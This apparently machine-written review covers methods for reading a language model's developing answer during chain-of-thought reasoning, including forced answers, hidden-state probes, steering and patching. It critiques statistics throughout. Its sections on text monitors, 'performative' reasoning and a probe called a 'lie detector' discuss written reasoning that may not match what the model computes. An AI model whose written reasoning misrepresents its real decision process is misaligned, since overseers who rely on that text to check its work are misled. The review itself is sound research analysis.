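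Hwang and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so their curves do not have this sampling error. But Datta and colleagues found brief flips, which show that forced answers can also fluctuate from one sentence to the next. Hwang and colleagues report that sharp jumps occurred consistently when the model reached the correct answer. A probability that starts low and ends near 1 must rise somewhere, so the evidence for a sudden jump has to come from its size and width, and the detector doesn't set a minimum for either.

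They used the jump to study the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. They labelled each "wait" before the jump as rethinking and each one after it as recalling. These labels depend only on position relative to the jump, so they would be arbitrary if the jump were.

The main comparison was between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the DeepSeek model, but the DeepSeek model's uses of the word were about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points. Rises that large are unlikely to be noise, but several uses of "wait" can precede the same rise, so the comparison depends partly on how often and where each model writes the word.

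Hwang and colleagues describe these results as correlations. In a separate experiment, they prevented the models from writing several words, including "wait" and "alternatively". Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the DeepSeek model but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1. Because they suppressed the words together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of "wait".

### The potential of a prefix

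*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for sudden changes. The paper defines the potential of a prefix as the continuation probability of the correct answer, G_k(a*), and estimates it from 128 samples at each point.

The researchers divided each chain into 20 parts and kept only chains that ended correctly, on questions that the model did not always solve. They then counted four patterns:

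- **Insight:** a rise of more than 40 points between successive readings, excluding the last two steps.
- **Tangent:** a total drop of at least 30 points, which could take several steps.
- **Late spike:** a potential below 5% at the second-to-last reading, which they interpret as a lucky guess.
- **Monotone curve:** no drop of more than 10 points between successive readings.

The table shows the percentage of correct chains with each pattern on the 2024 AIME.

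| Model | Tangent | Insight | Late spike | Monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

With 128 samples, the standard error of a difference between two readings is at most about 6 points, so a rise of 40 points is very unlikely to be noise. Many correct chains contained a large, fairly sudden change, but in a long chain, a change within one twentieth of the text can span hundreds of tokens.

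The test for monotone curves is much less reliable. If the true potential stayed at 50%, sampling error alone would produce a drop of more than 10 points in roughly two out of three sets of 20 readings, so the figures in the last column are probably too low. The results also don't clearly support the claim by Bachmann and colleagues that tangents are more common in reasoning models, since both Llama models had more of them than Qwen3-32B.

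Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of correct chains can never fall from one token to the next, and they describe the erratic individual curves as going against this result. But the theorem describes an average over chains selected for their outcome. Take the earlier example of a 50% chance of success that is equally likely to become 80% or 20%. Of the chains that end correctly, 80% will have gone up and 20% will have gone down:

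.8 × .80 + .2 × .20 = .68

The average potential of correct chains rose from 50% to 68%, but one in five of these chains fell to 20%, so drops in individual successful chains are expected.

Jumps also don't always occur at the step a person would find hardest. In a problem about a woman's walking speed, a small Qwen2.5 model gained little potential from setting up the equations and finding the speed. It gained much more from the apparently easier steps of calculating the time she spent in a coffee shop and adding up the total. The model could usually find the speed, but it often failed on the steps that followed.

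A flat stretch also does not mean that the reasoning was unnecessary. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a model might need to write out the steps of a long multiplication, but doing so would not raise the potential if the model always got the multiplication right.

### Repeated readings and a no-change baseline

To tell a real change from noise, researchers need to know how much the readings vary at a single checkpoint. When the readings come from sampled continuations, researchers can draw two separate sets from the same prefix and measure the distance between them. If that distance is usually about .20, a distance of .20 between different checkpoints is no evidence of change.

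A reshuffling test can use the existing samples. Suppose three of eight continuations end with C at one checkpoint and six of eight at the next, with B as the only other answer. The measured distance between the two checkpoints is .375. If all 16 answers were pooled and split at random into two groups of eight, the distance would be at least that large 31% of the time, so the apparent rise could easily be chance.

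This calculation applies to a pair of checkpoints chosen in advance. If researchers instead search the whole curve for its largest rise, they should use a baseline that accounts for the search. They could generate many artificial curves from a constant distribution, with the same number of checkpoints and samples, and find the largest rise in each. A real jump should exceed most of these rises. To show that the change was sudden as well as large, they would also need to compare the curve with artificial ones that rise gradually and have the same amount of noise.

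Repeating a forced-answer reading on the same text does not measure this kind of instability. Researchers can instead cut the chain one sentence earlier or later, or use a second suffix, and see how much the shares change. If they typically change by .10, either B or C could take the lead at 50%, where they are tied, but C would still lead at 75%, where it is ahead by .50.

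## Testing what a trajectory reflects

If a person who read only the first half of the reasoning in the running example also hesitated between B and C, the tie at the 50% checkpoint might come from the text. A general objection to forced answers is that they may show what a reader can infer from a partial chain of thought, which could differ from what the model was computing when it wrote that text.

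The objection is only partly right. A language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a suffix leaves the activations over the prefix unchanged. The forced answer can therefore draw on whatever the model had computed by the checkpoint, as Boppana and colleagues point out. But the model also does new computation while it reads the suffix, and may infer something from the prefix that it had not inferred before. A forced answer mixes the two, and separating them takes experiments that change the text, the model that reads it, or the activations.

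### Replacing the reasoning with other text

Ballon and colleagues repeated their forced-answer readings with three kinds of substitute text, each as long as the original prefix:

- **Random tokens**, drawn from the model's whole vocabulary, test whether length alone matters.
- **Another question's reasoning**, cut to the same length, keeps the style of a chain of thought but not its subject.
- **Shuffled tokens** from the original prefix keep its words and numbers but destroy their order.

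The table shows how far each full-length text changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no reasoning.

| Model and test | Original reasoning | Random tokens | Another question's reasoning | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
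| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | +25.1 | −0.2 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | +30.8 | −3.9 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

The original reasoning raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Random tokens changed it by between −3.9 and +4.2 points, so length explains little of the gain. Accuracy was also at least 13 points higher with the original reasoning than with any substitute. Ballon and colleagues pooled three runs of each question in their significance tests, which overstates the amount of independent data, but differences this large would almost certainly remain significant under a stricter test.

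Giving models the reasoning from another question changed their accuracy by −18.4 to +3.0 points. In the worst case, gpt-oss-20b fell from 42.5% to 24.1% on MMLU-Pro, even though its prompt still contained the right question. The irrelevant reasoning evidently made it miss answers it could have given immediately. It may have copied the answer letter that this reasoning favoured. Researchers could check this by comparing its forced answers with the answers to the other questions.

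Shuffled chains raised accuracy by 0.3 to 10.8 points, or between 1% and 39% of the gain from the original chains. Word order clearly matters, but a shuffled chain still contains each option letter as often as the original. A model could sometimes do well by choosing the letter that appears most often. Deleting the letters before shuffling would show how much of the remaining gain depends on them.

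These figures describe complete chains, which often state their answer near the end, so part of the original text's advantage may come from the model copying that answer. To support a claim about the 50% checkpoint, researchers would need to substitute other text for the first half of the reasoning and compare it with the original at that checkpoint.

None of the substitutes resolves the opening objection, because a human reader would also do better with the original notes than with shuffled ones. Ballon and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how the text affects answers, not whether it reflects the model's decision process.

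### Giving the reasoning to another model

A more direct test is to give the prefix to a model that did not generate it. The second model has the same text but none of the original model's activations. If it gives the same forced answer, the text may be enough to explain the reading.

Ballon and colleagues did this with prefixes that had led the writer to a wrong forced answer. The second model, usually stronger than the writer, either answered immediately or continued the reasoning before answering. The rescue rate is how often it gave the correct answer, and the anchoring rate is how often it repeated the writer's wrong one. The ranges in the table cover all model pairs.

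| Rate and test | Immediate answer, 20% prefix | Immediate answer, 80% prefix | After continuing, 20% prefix | After continuing, 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, GPQA Diamond | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |
| Rescue, MMLU-Pro | 13.9–29.5% | 9.2–23.9% | 46.4–69.4% | 21.2–45.4% |
| Anchoring, GPQA Diamond | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |
| Anchoring, MMLU-Pro | 28.3–42.2% | 56.6–74.8% | 14.2–23.9% | 40.2–60.3% |

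When given an 80% prefix and made to answer at once, all the second models repeated the writer's wrong answer more than half the time. Most MMLU-Pro questions have nine wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would match the writer's choice about one time in nine. Late in a chain, the text therefore seems to account for many wrong forced answers. But models can also share a misconception. Asking the second model the same questions without a prefix would show how often that happens.

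The same missing comparison makes the rescue rates hard to interpret. Ballon and colleagues conclude that incorrect reasoning contains a signal that stronger models can recover. When gpt-oss-120b continued from Qwen3-4B's prefixes on GPQA Diamond, it averaged 62.2% accuracy. But with its own reasoning it answers 73.1% of all the questions on that test correctly, so it may have solved the problems without using the prefixes.

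Rescue also became less common as the prefixes grew longer, possibly because a long wrong argument is harder to escape. Part of the decline is probably a selection effect, because the questions that the writer still gets wrong at 80% tend to be harder. At 20%, its answer is often wrong only because it has not finished.

Further reasoning raised the rescue rate for every pair of models. When gpt-oss-120b took over from gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro, its average rescue rate was 17.7% with immediate answers and 61.1% after further reasoning. Forcing an immediate answer can therefore greatly understate how often a second model would correct an inherited mistake.

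For the running example, researchers could ask several other models the question, both with and without the first half of the reasoning. If the models favoured C without the reasoning but split evenly between B and C with it, the reasoning text would be a likely cause of the tie. If they clearly favoured C in both cases, the tie would more likely come from the original model or its response to the suffix.

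### What depends on the text and what depends on the reader

The leading option and the probabilities of the others may have different causes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had seven reasoning models read each other's chains of thought, which gave 49 combinations of reader and text. The models answered questions about short texts on which people often disagree, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each example had labels from 100 people, so the researchers could compare a model's whole distribution with the distribution of human labels.

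They then used analysis of variance, which splits the differences among the 49 results into a share due to the reader, a share due to the source of the text, and a remainder. They repeated this after each tenth of the reasoning. The table gives the results for MNLI, a task with three options. Distance is the difference between the model's distribution and the human one, and ranking is how closely the order of the options matches between the two.

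| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy: reader | Accuracy: text | Distance: reader | Distance: text | Ranking: reader | Ranking: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.2% | 4.3% | 89.3% | 4.2% | 88.0% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 38.3% | 86.4% | 7.0% | 73.3% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 65.2% | 84.3% | 8.5% | 73.0% | 16.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 83.3% | 8.7% | 71.1% | 13.1% |

By the end, accuracy depended almost entirely on which model's reasoning had been read, while the rest of the distribution still depended mostly on the model reading it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought determines the top answer and the model's own tendencies determine how it treats the alternatives. In their abstract, they attribute over 80% of the ranking to the reading model, which matches their result on SNLI (81.7%) but not on MNLI. The third task has only two options, so its ranking is equivalent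 to its accuracy.

The 99.5% describes differences in average accuracy, so it does not mean that the text determined 99.5% of individual answers. Two readers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. A small share for the text would not mean that the text was useless either, because the share would be zero if every model's reasoning helped every reader equally.

Even so, different readers of the same half-finished text clearly differed in accuracy on MNLI, so the text alone did not determine their readings. The opening objection therefore seems stronger for late checkpoints than for early ones, though this varies by task. At the halfway point, the text's share of accuracy was already 32.4% on SNLI and 41.7% on the two-option task.

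On MNLI, much of the text's influence came from its last tenth. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning often ends with an explicit conclusion, which every reader can copy. In the running example, C's final lead might likewise come from a closing sentence, while the small differences between A, B and D may reflect the model more than the argument.

### How a hidden-state probe works

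Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict answers from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, without using a suffix. They had each model answer thousands of MMLU questions and saved its activations at every token. They then trained the probes on activations from random prefixes of these responses to predict the letter the model eventually chose.

A probe that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, with an accuracy of 31.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which combine information from all the tokens so far:

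w_i = exp(x_i · q) / Σ_j exp(x_j · q)

P(a) = softmax(W Σ_i w_i x_i + b)_a

Here x_i is the list of activations at token i. The learned vector q sets each token's weight w_i, and W and b turn the weighted average into a score for each option. This probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88.0% accuracy on 528 held-out questions, averaged over all positions. Without retraining, it reached 67.8% on GPQA Diamond, while the gpt-oss-120b probe reached 50.7%.

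Training penalises the probe by −ln P(a) for the answer a that the model finally gave. Suppose 100 prefixes look the same to the probe, and the model ended with C after 70 of them. If the probe gives C a probability of p, its average penalty is:

−.7 ln p − .3 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = .7. A well-trained probe therefore estimates how often the model will end with each answer, which is the continuation distribution.

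At the 50% checkpoint of the running example, the continuation probability of C was .70, while B and C had equal forced-answer probabilities. An accurate probe would therefore favour C at this checkpoint. This would not show that the model was concealing a preference for C, because it might not have worked out C yet. Researchers who want to know whether activations contain the forced answer should train a second probe on forced answers and compare that one instead.

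Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels, which scored 28.2%, about chance. They took this as evidence that their main probe reads out information already in the activations and does not solve the questions itself. But even a very powerful probe would fail this test, because random labels offer no pattern that could carry over to new questions. The probe's simplicity is a better reason to think it does little reasoning of its own. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best layer and training settings by test accuracy, which would slightly inflate the reported results.

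### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

The same study compared the probes and forced answers with a text monitor, a language model that reads the partial reasoning and predicts the final answer. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

To compare the methods, the researchers measured how fast each one's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed. They call the difference between another method's rate of increase and the monitor's the performativity rate. A performativity rate near zero means the reasoning revealed the answer about as fast as the other method became able to predict it.

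| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | .012 | .010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | .227 | .185 |

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no such gap on the harder GPQA Diamond questions. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of performative reasoning on GPQA Diamond was about half its rate on MMLU.

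The gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. On an easy question, a capable reader could name the model's likely answer before reading any reasoning, but this monitor had to reply "N/A". A large gap therefore shows that the outcome was predictable before the text indicated it, not that the text misrepresented what the model was doing. Letting the monitor use its own knowledge would test whether the activations reveal more than the question and text do.

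Forced answers sometimes predicted the outcome better than the probes did. When the two disagreed near the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer was right more often, whereas the probe was right more often for gpt-oss-120b on the same questions. In two of the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that these models may have relied too heavily on the calculation in progress, as can happen when a suffix interrupts it.

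If a probe's confidence reflects real uncertainty, the model should reconsider less often when that confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1. In the 215 of 522 responses where the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there, the model changed direction 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. However, easy questions could explain both the high confidence and the fewer changes of direction.

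Timing would be stronger evidence. In one response about Python, the probe favoured an answer based on version 2 of the language until the reasoning turned to version 3, when the text and the probe both changed. But the responses showed no consistent pattern. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond, and the results changed substantially with a different window or threshold.

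### The forecasting results

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also uses forced answers and probes, but it does not directly compare the two methods. Its forced answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model. Most of its probes used an 8-billion-parameter one, and they predicted whether a forecast would be correct, not which answer the model would give.

The model's forced answer matched its usual free answer 67% of the time (64% and 56% on two other sets). The study takes this as a sign that the model had mostly chosen its answer before reasoning. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led back to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

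Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, because the smaller model's free answers to the same question often differed. The share that matched the most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers raised the temperature. Splitting each question's free answers into two groups and comparing the most common answer in each would show how much agreement to expect when both answers come after reasoning.

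Before any reasoning, the probes could separate correct from incorrect forecasts with an AUC of about .76, and a probe read late in the reasoning did no better. This seems to support the claim of early decisions, but a probe could also predict correctness by detecting whether the news articles in the prompt contained the answer, even if the model had not yet chosen one. The smaller model was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on only 26–33% when they did not.

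In another experiment, the researchers removed one article at a time, which moved the stated probability by more than .05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. The study calls the probe a lie detector because it registered changes that the text did not seem to show.

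Changes in the probe correlated at .565 with changes in the stated probability, compared with .215 for changes in the text. But the first figure includes 489 cases with a fabricated article added to the prompt and the second does not, so comparing them may be misleading. The text measure also counted overlapping words and characters, which could miss a small but important change in the argument. The probe did respond to the evidence, but the experiment does not establish that the reasoning was a lie.

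### Comparing probes on different models' activations

A probe can also be accurate because the activations encode the text, and the text reveals the answer. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reasoning written by Llama-3.2 3B. The researchers trained one probe on Llama's activations and another on those of Gemma-2 2B, which had read the same text but not written it. Both probes had to predict Llama's continuation distribution, which the researchers estimated by branching at each token, as Bigelow and colleagues had done with GPT-3.5.

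On ten algebra problems, the prediction error was .11 with Llama's activations and .19 with Gemma's, where zero is perfect. Always predicting the most common outcome gave an error of .85. Gemma's activations therefore gave about 89% of the improvement over this baseline that Llama's did, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the text.

Zur and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as a sign that Llama's activations contain information about its decision that the text lacks. That is plausible, but Gemma is a smaller model and may have understood the reasoning less well. Both probes would probably do worse on new questions, because the test positions came from the same chains as the training positions and neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcomes. Still, this comparison addresses the opening objection more directly than the others do, and it would be valuable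 to run it on a large reasoning model.

### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

Zur and colleagues used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it writes. For a chosen answer, they collected 500 responses that ended with it and 500 that did not. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first and added the result at different points in a response. From each point they sampled ten continuations and counted how many more ended with the chosen answer than without steering.

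One problem asks for the profit or loss on a book that would make a 10% profit at a price of 27.50 but sells for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but Llama answered a 3% loss. Before Llama wrote the word "loss", steering could often change its answer to the correct one. At that word, the continuation distribution moved sharply towards a loss, and steering almost stopped working. Across the response, steering success correlated with the correct answer's continuation probability at .57, with both on a logarithmic scale.

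The researchers conclude that models are easiest to steer before they have committed to an answer. A simpler explanation is that once the model has written "loss", answering "profit" would contradict the text. They also calculated the steering numbers from positions near the end of responses, where the answer had probably already appeared, so steering may have made the model more likely to write a particular answer without changing its reasoning. The experiment covered only four problems, and ten continuations give only a rough estimate at each point.

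In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic problems where every intermediate value is known, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each position, layer and variable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe identified the value of A 18.1% of the time before the reasoning began and 100% of the time during it. Probes usually detected a value a few tokens before the model wrote it. Eight other models showed the same pattern on a slightly easier type of problem.

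They then used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different problem. Suppose the correct answer is 7 for the current problem and 6 for the other. If patching the activations at some part of the text changes the output from 7 to 6, the answer depends on those activations. Once the model had written its reasoning, patching that reasoning, especially the later steps, could change the answer, but patching the original question did not.

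Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation. For these problems, there is good evidence that the models had not already computed the answer before writing the steps. However, the activations over a written "5" also encode that digit, so patching them may be much like changing the text. The prompt also included worked examples that taught the models to solve each problem in fixed steps. A model that recalls a fact to answer an MMLU question could behave very differently.

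The following table compares the tests.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens of equal length | That the gain comes from length alone | Whether style, vocabulary or argument produces it |
| Another question's reasoning | That any text in the style of reasoning would help | Whether a reader could infer the answer from the relevant text |
| Shuffled tokens | That the words produce the whole gain without their order | Whether the model follows the argument or copies a stated conclusion |
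| The same prefix given to another model | That a reading requires the writer's own activations, if the second model reproduces it | Whether both models would give that answer without the prefix |
| Probe trained on final answers | That the outcome is unpredictable from the activations before it appears in the text | Whether the model has already reached the answer, and whether it uses the information |
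| Text monitor that may not solve the question | That the text has clearly indicated an answer, if the monitor is reliable | Whether a reader with relevant knowledge could predict it |
| Probe on another model's activations | That the writer's activations are needed for an accurate prediction, if both probes do equally well | Whether a difference comes from hidden information or from the second model's weaker understanding |
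| Steering | That the added activations have no effect on the answer | Whether they change the reasoning or only favour certain words |
| Activation patching | That the answer is independent of the replaced activations | Whether those activations contain hidden work or only a record of the text |

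## What averages over many questions show, and when stopping early helps

Claims that longer reasoning helps or harms a model are usually based on accuracy averaged over many questions. At each length, that average often includes only the chains of thought still running. Chains for easy questions tend to finish first, so the average can fall with length even if no answer gets worse.

### A falling average with no worse answers

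Suppose a model writes four chains, and researchers force an answer from every running chain after 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

| Chain | Forced answer at 1,000 tokens | Forced answer at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| P | Right | Chain has finished |
| Q | Right | Chain has finished |
| R | Right | Right |
| S | Wrong | Wrong |

No answer has changed, but accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75% to 50% because P and Q are no longer included in the average.

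Zhou and colleagues use an exact formula to separate the two possible causes of such a fall. Let A(T) be 1 if the forced answer after T tokens is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let τ be the length at which the chain ends, and let M(T) be the accuracy among chains still running at T. For a later length T′, adding and subtracting the earlier accuracy of the chains that last until T′ gives:

M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + { E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T] }

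The part before the plus sign is the change in accuracy within the same chains. It equals the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The part in braces is the effect of some chains dropping out. In the example, R and S have an accuracy of 50% at both lengths, so the change within chains is zero. At 1,000 tokens, their accuracy was 25 points below the average for all four chains, which accounts for the fall.

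If the answer for S had become correct by 2,000 tokens, accuracy for R and S would have risen by 50 points. The curve would have risen by only 25 points, from 75% to 100%, because losing P and Q would have hidden half of the improvement.

### The split in measured chains

Zhou and colleagues applied the formula to six small reasoning models, mostly on MATH-500. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and added up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

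| Model | Change in the curve | Change within the same chains | Change in which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

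For five of the models, the curve fell while answers within the chains that were still running improved on balance. The improvement's 95% confidence interval was 2.1 to 14.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12.6 to 27.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The larger model's gain looks more than twice as big, but the researchers gave it harder problems and ran it at lower numerical precision to save memory. On the same problems and at the same precision, the smaller model gained 15.0 points.

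The evidence is weaker for very long reasoning. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's curve fell by 28.6 points after the 4,096-token mark. The change in which chains remained contributed −36.5 points, more than the entire fall. Improvement within chains contributed an estimated +7.9 points, but the interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so answers may have stayed the same or become slightly worse.

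A check without forced answers supports the same conclusion. Across chains of different final lengths, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every extra 512 tokens on both main models. Among chains that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger. Many of the longest chains were wrong because they hit the token limit, not because the model finished with a worse answer.

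### Following the same chains

Each 512-token interval in the table has a different set of chains still running, so the totals are not gains for any one group. To follow particular chains, researchers can select all those that reach a given length and plot that group's accuracy at every earlier checkpoint.

Zhou and colleagues found that these curves were flat or rising. Over the last 512 tokens, accuracy fell by 0.7 points in 151 chains from the smaller model and rose by 2.1 points in 97 chains from the larger one, though both intervals included zero. These chains seem to be the ones that reached the token limit, so the results apply to the hardest problems.

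To keep every question in the average, researchers can carry forward the final answers of finished chains. In the four-chain example, this gives 75% at both lengths. Cutting finished chains at percentages of their length, as Ballon and colleagues did, also includes every chain at every checkpoint, so the rise in accuracy they reported can't come from chains dropping out.

Some answers can get worse even when accuracy improves overall. If ten chains go from wrong to right and four go from right to wrong, the net change within chains is positive. For example, some of the 379 correct forced answers described earlier became wrong when generation continued.

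### Whether answers get worse at later exits

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such losses in individual chains. They stopped stored chains at random positions and sampled eight answers at each position. If more reasoning never hurts, the chance of a correct answer should rise or stay level from one position to the next. With eight samples, some apparent falls are inevitable, so the researchers estimated how large these falls would be by chance.

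Suppose the model gives 4, 7 and 5 correct answers out of eight at three successive positions. Of the three pairs of positions, only the last two positions show a fall in accuracy, of .25, so the average fall is .25/3, or .083. The best-fitting sequence that never falls is .50, .75, .75, obtained by averaging the last two results. Samples drawn from that sequence would show an average fall of about .04 by chance, so the observed fall exceeds the chance level by about .04.

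The excess averaged 1.17 percentage points across the chains tested. The largest was 3.55 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and that sampling noise doesn't fully explain this.

However, the method probably underestimates the noise. When accuracy happens to rise by chance, the fitted sequence includes the rise as if it were real, so samples drawn from it show fewer falls than the true process would. With two positions and a constant 50% chance of a correct answer, the calculation would leave a spurious excess of about 3 points on average. The bias is smaller when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and it depends on the number of positions. Running the same test on simulated flat curves would show how much of the 1.17 points comes from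 this bias.

Even if the whole excess is real, it doesn't conflict with the survivorship result. Nguyen and colleagues also found that average accuracy rose with more reasoning. Their test compares positions within the same chain, so chains that finish early can't create a fall. It counts falls without subtracting rises, so it can detect falls even when a model gains more correct answers than it loses.

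They also measured how often later attempts failed after an earlier stopping method had answered correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 0.8% of cases on the 2026 AIME but 13.3% on GPQA Diamond. Those rates are not corrected for chance, and a correct guess on a four-option question can easily be followed by an incorrect one.

### Whether confidence predicts correctness

Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rises along the chain for right and wrong answers alike, so users cannot rely on a rise alone to decide when to trust a model. A useful trajectory score has to depend on how high the curve is, how early it rises or how steady it is.

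Wang and Zhu mention *Chain-of-Probe* (2025) as an earlier attempt to examine step by step whether reasoning is needed. Yu and colleagues designed STEP to predict, from their line-by-line readings, whether a finished chain ended with the right answer. It combines the final answer's shares in one of three ways:

- **The mean share** gives every step equal weight.
- **The margin score** uses the gap between the two leading options at each step, passed through an S-shaped function that limits the effect of very large gaps.
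- **The weighted mean** gives step i of T a weight of exp(βi/T), so later steps count for more when β is positive.

In the running example, C's shares at the four checkpoints after the start are .30, .40, .70 and .92. The mean share is .58, and the weighted mean with β = 5 is .83. A cruder method would count the checkpoints where C led, which gives two out of four, or three if the tie counts. This would treat a share of .70 the same as a share of .92.

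The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on four multiple-choice tests. Both models usually wrote fewer than ten steps. The table shows the AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The whole-text column gives the best of three scores based on the probabilities of all the generated tokens, the hidden-state column the best of three based on the model's activations, and the count column the best of three that use only which option led at each step.

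| Model and test | Whole text | Hidden states | Count of leading answers | Mean share | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | .540 | .649 | .707 | .752 | .759 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | .570 | .561 | .733 | .761 | .769 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Belebele (reading) | .554 | .558 | .789 | .836 | .842 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | .588 | .622 | .650 | .780 | .784 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | .498 | .592 | .775 | .821 | .823 |
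| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | .491 | .542 | .773 | .812 | .817 |
| Llama-3-8B, Belebele (reading) | .538 | .597 | .873 | .918 | .919 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | .487 | .578 | .846 | .888 | .892 |

The weighted mean scored .036 to .134 higher than the count. One likely reason is that the count gives the same top score to every chain in which one answer led throughout, while shares can still rank those chains. The advantage was less consistent for finding wrong answers. On Belebele, the count had higher average precision for both models, which measures how many of the flagged answers are really wrong.

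Giving later steps more weight raised the AUC by at most .008 over the simple mean, although Yu and colleagues credit it with the largest gains. Nearly all the improvement over the count came from using probabilities.

It is also unclear how much the trajectory matters. The AUC levelled off once β reached about 5 to 10. In a chain of five steps with β = 10, the last step has about 86% of the weight, so the last step alone might work almost as well as the full trajectory. The whole-text scores don't test this, because they average over every token the model wrote, and most of those tokens are not answers. A fair comparison would include the final answer's share at the last step and its share before any reasoning, which might mainly reflect how easy the question is.

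In the published curves, wrong answers level off below right ones on average. Yet Yu and colleagues explain the plateau at high β by saying that the model tends to be almost certain of its answer at the very end, whether it is right or wrong. A model with a firm misconception could give the wrong answer a high share throughout, and no score based on these shares would reveal the error.

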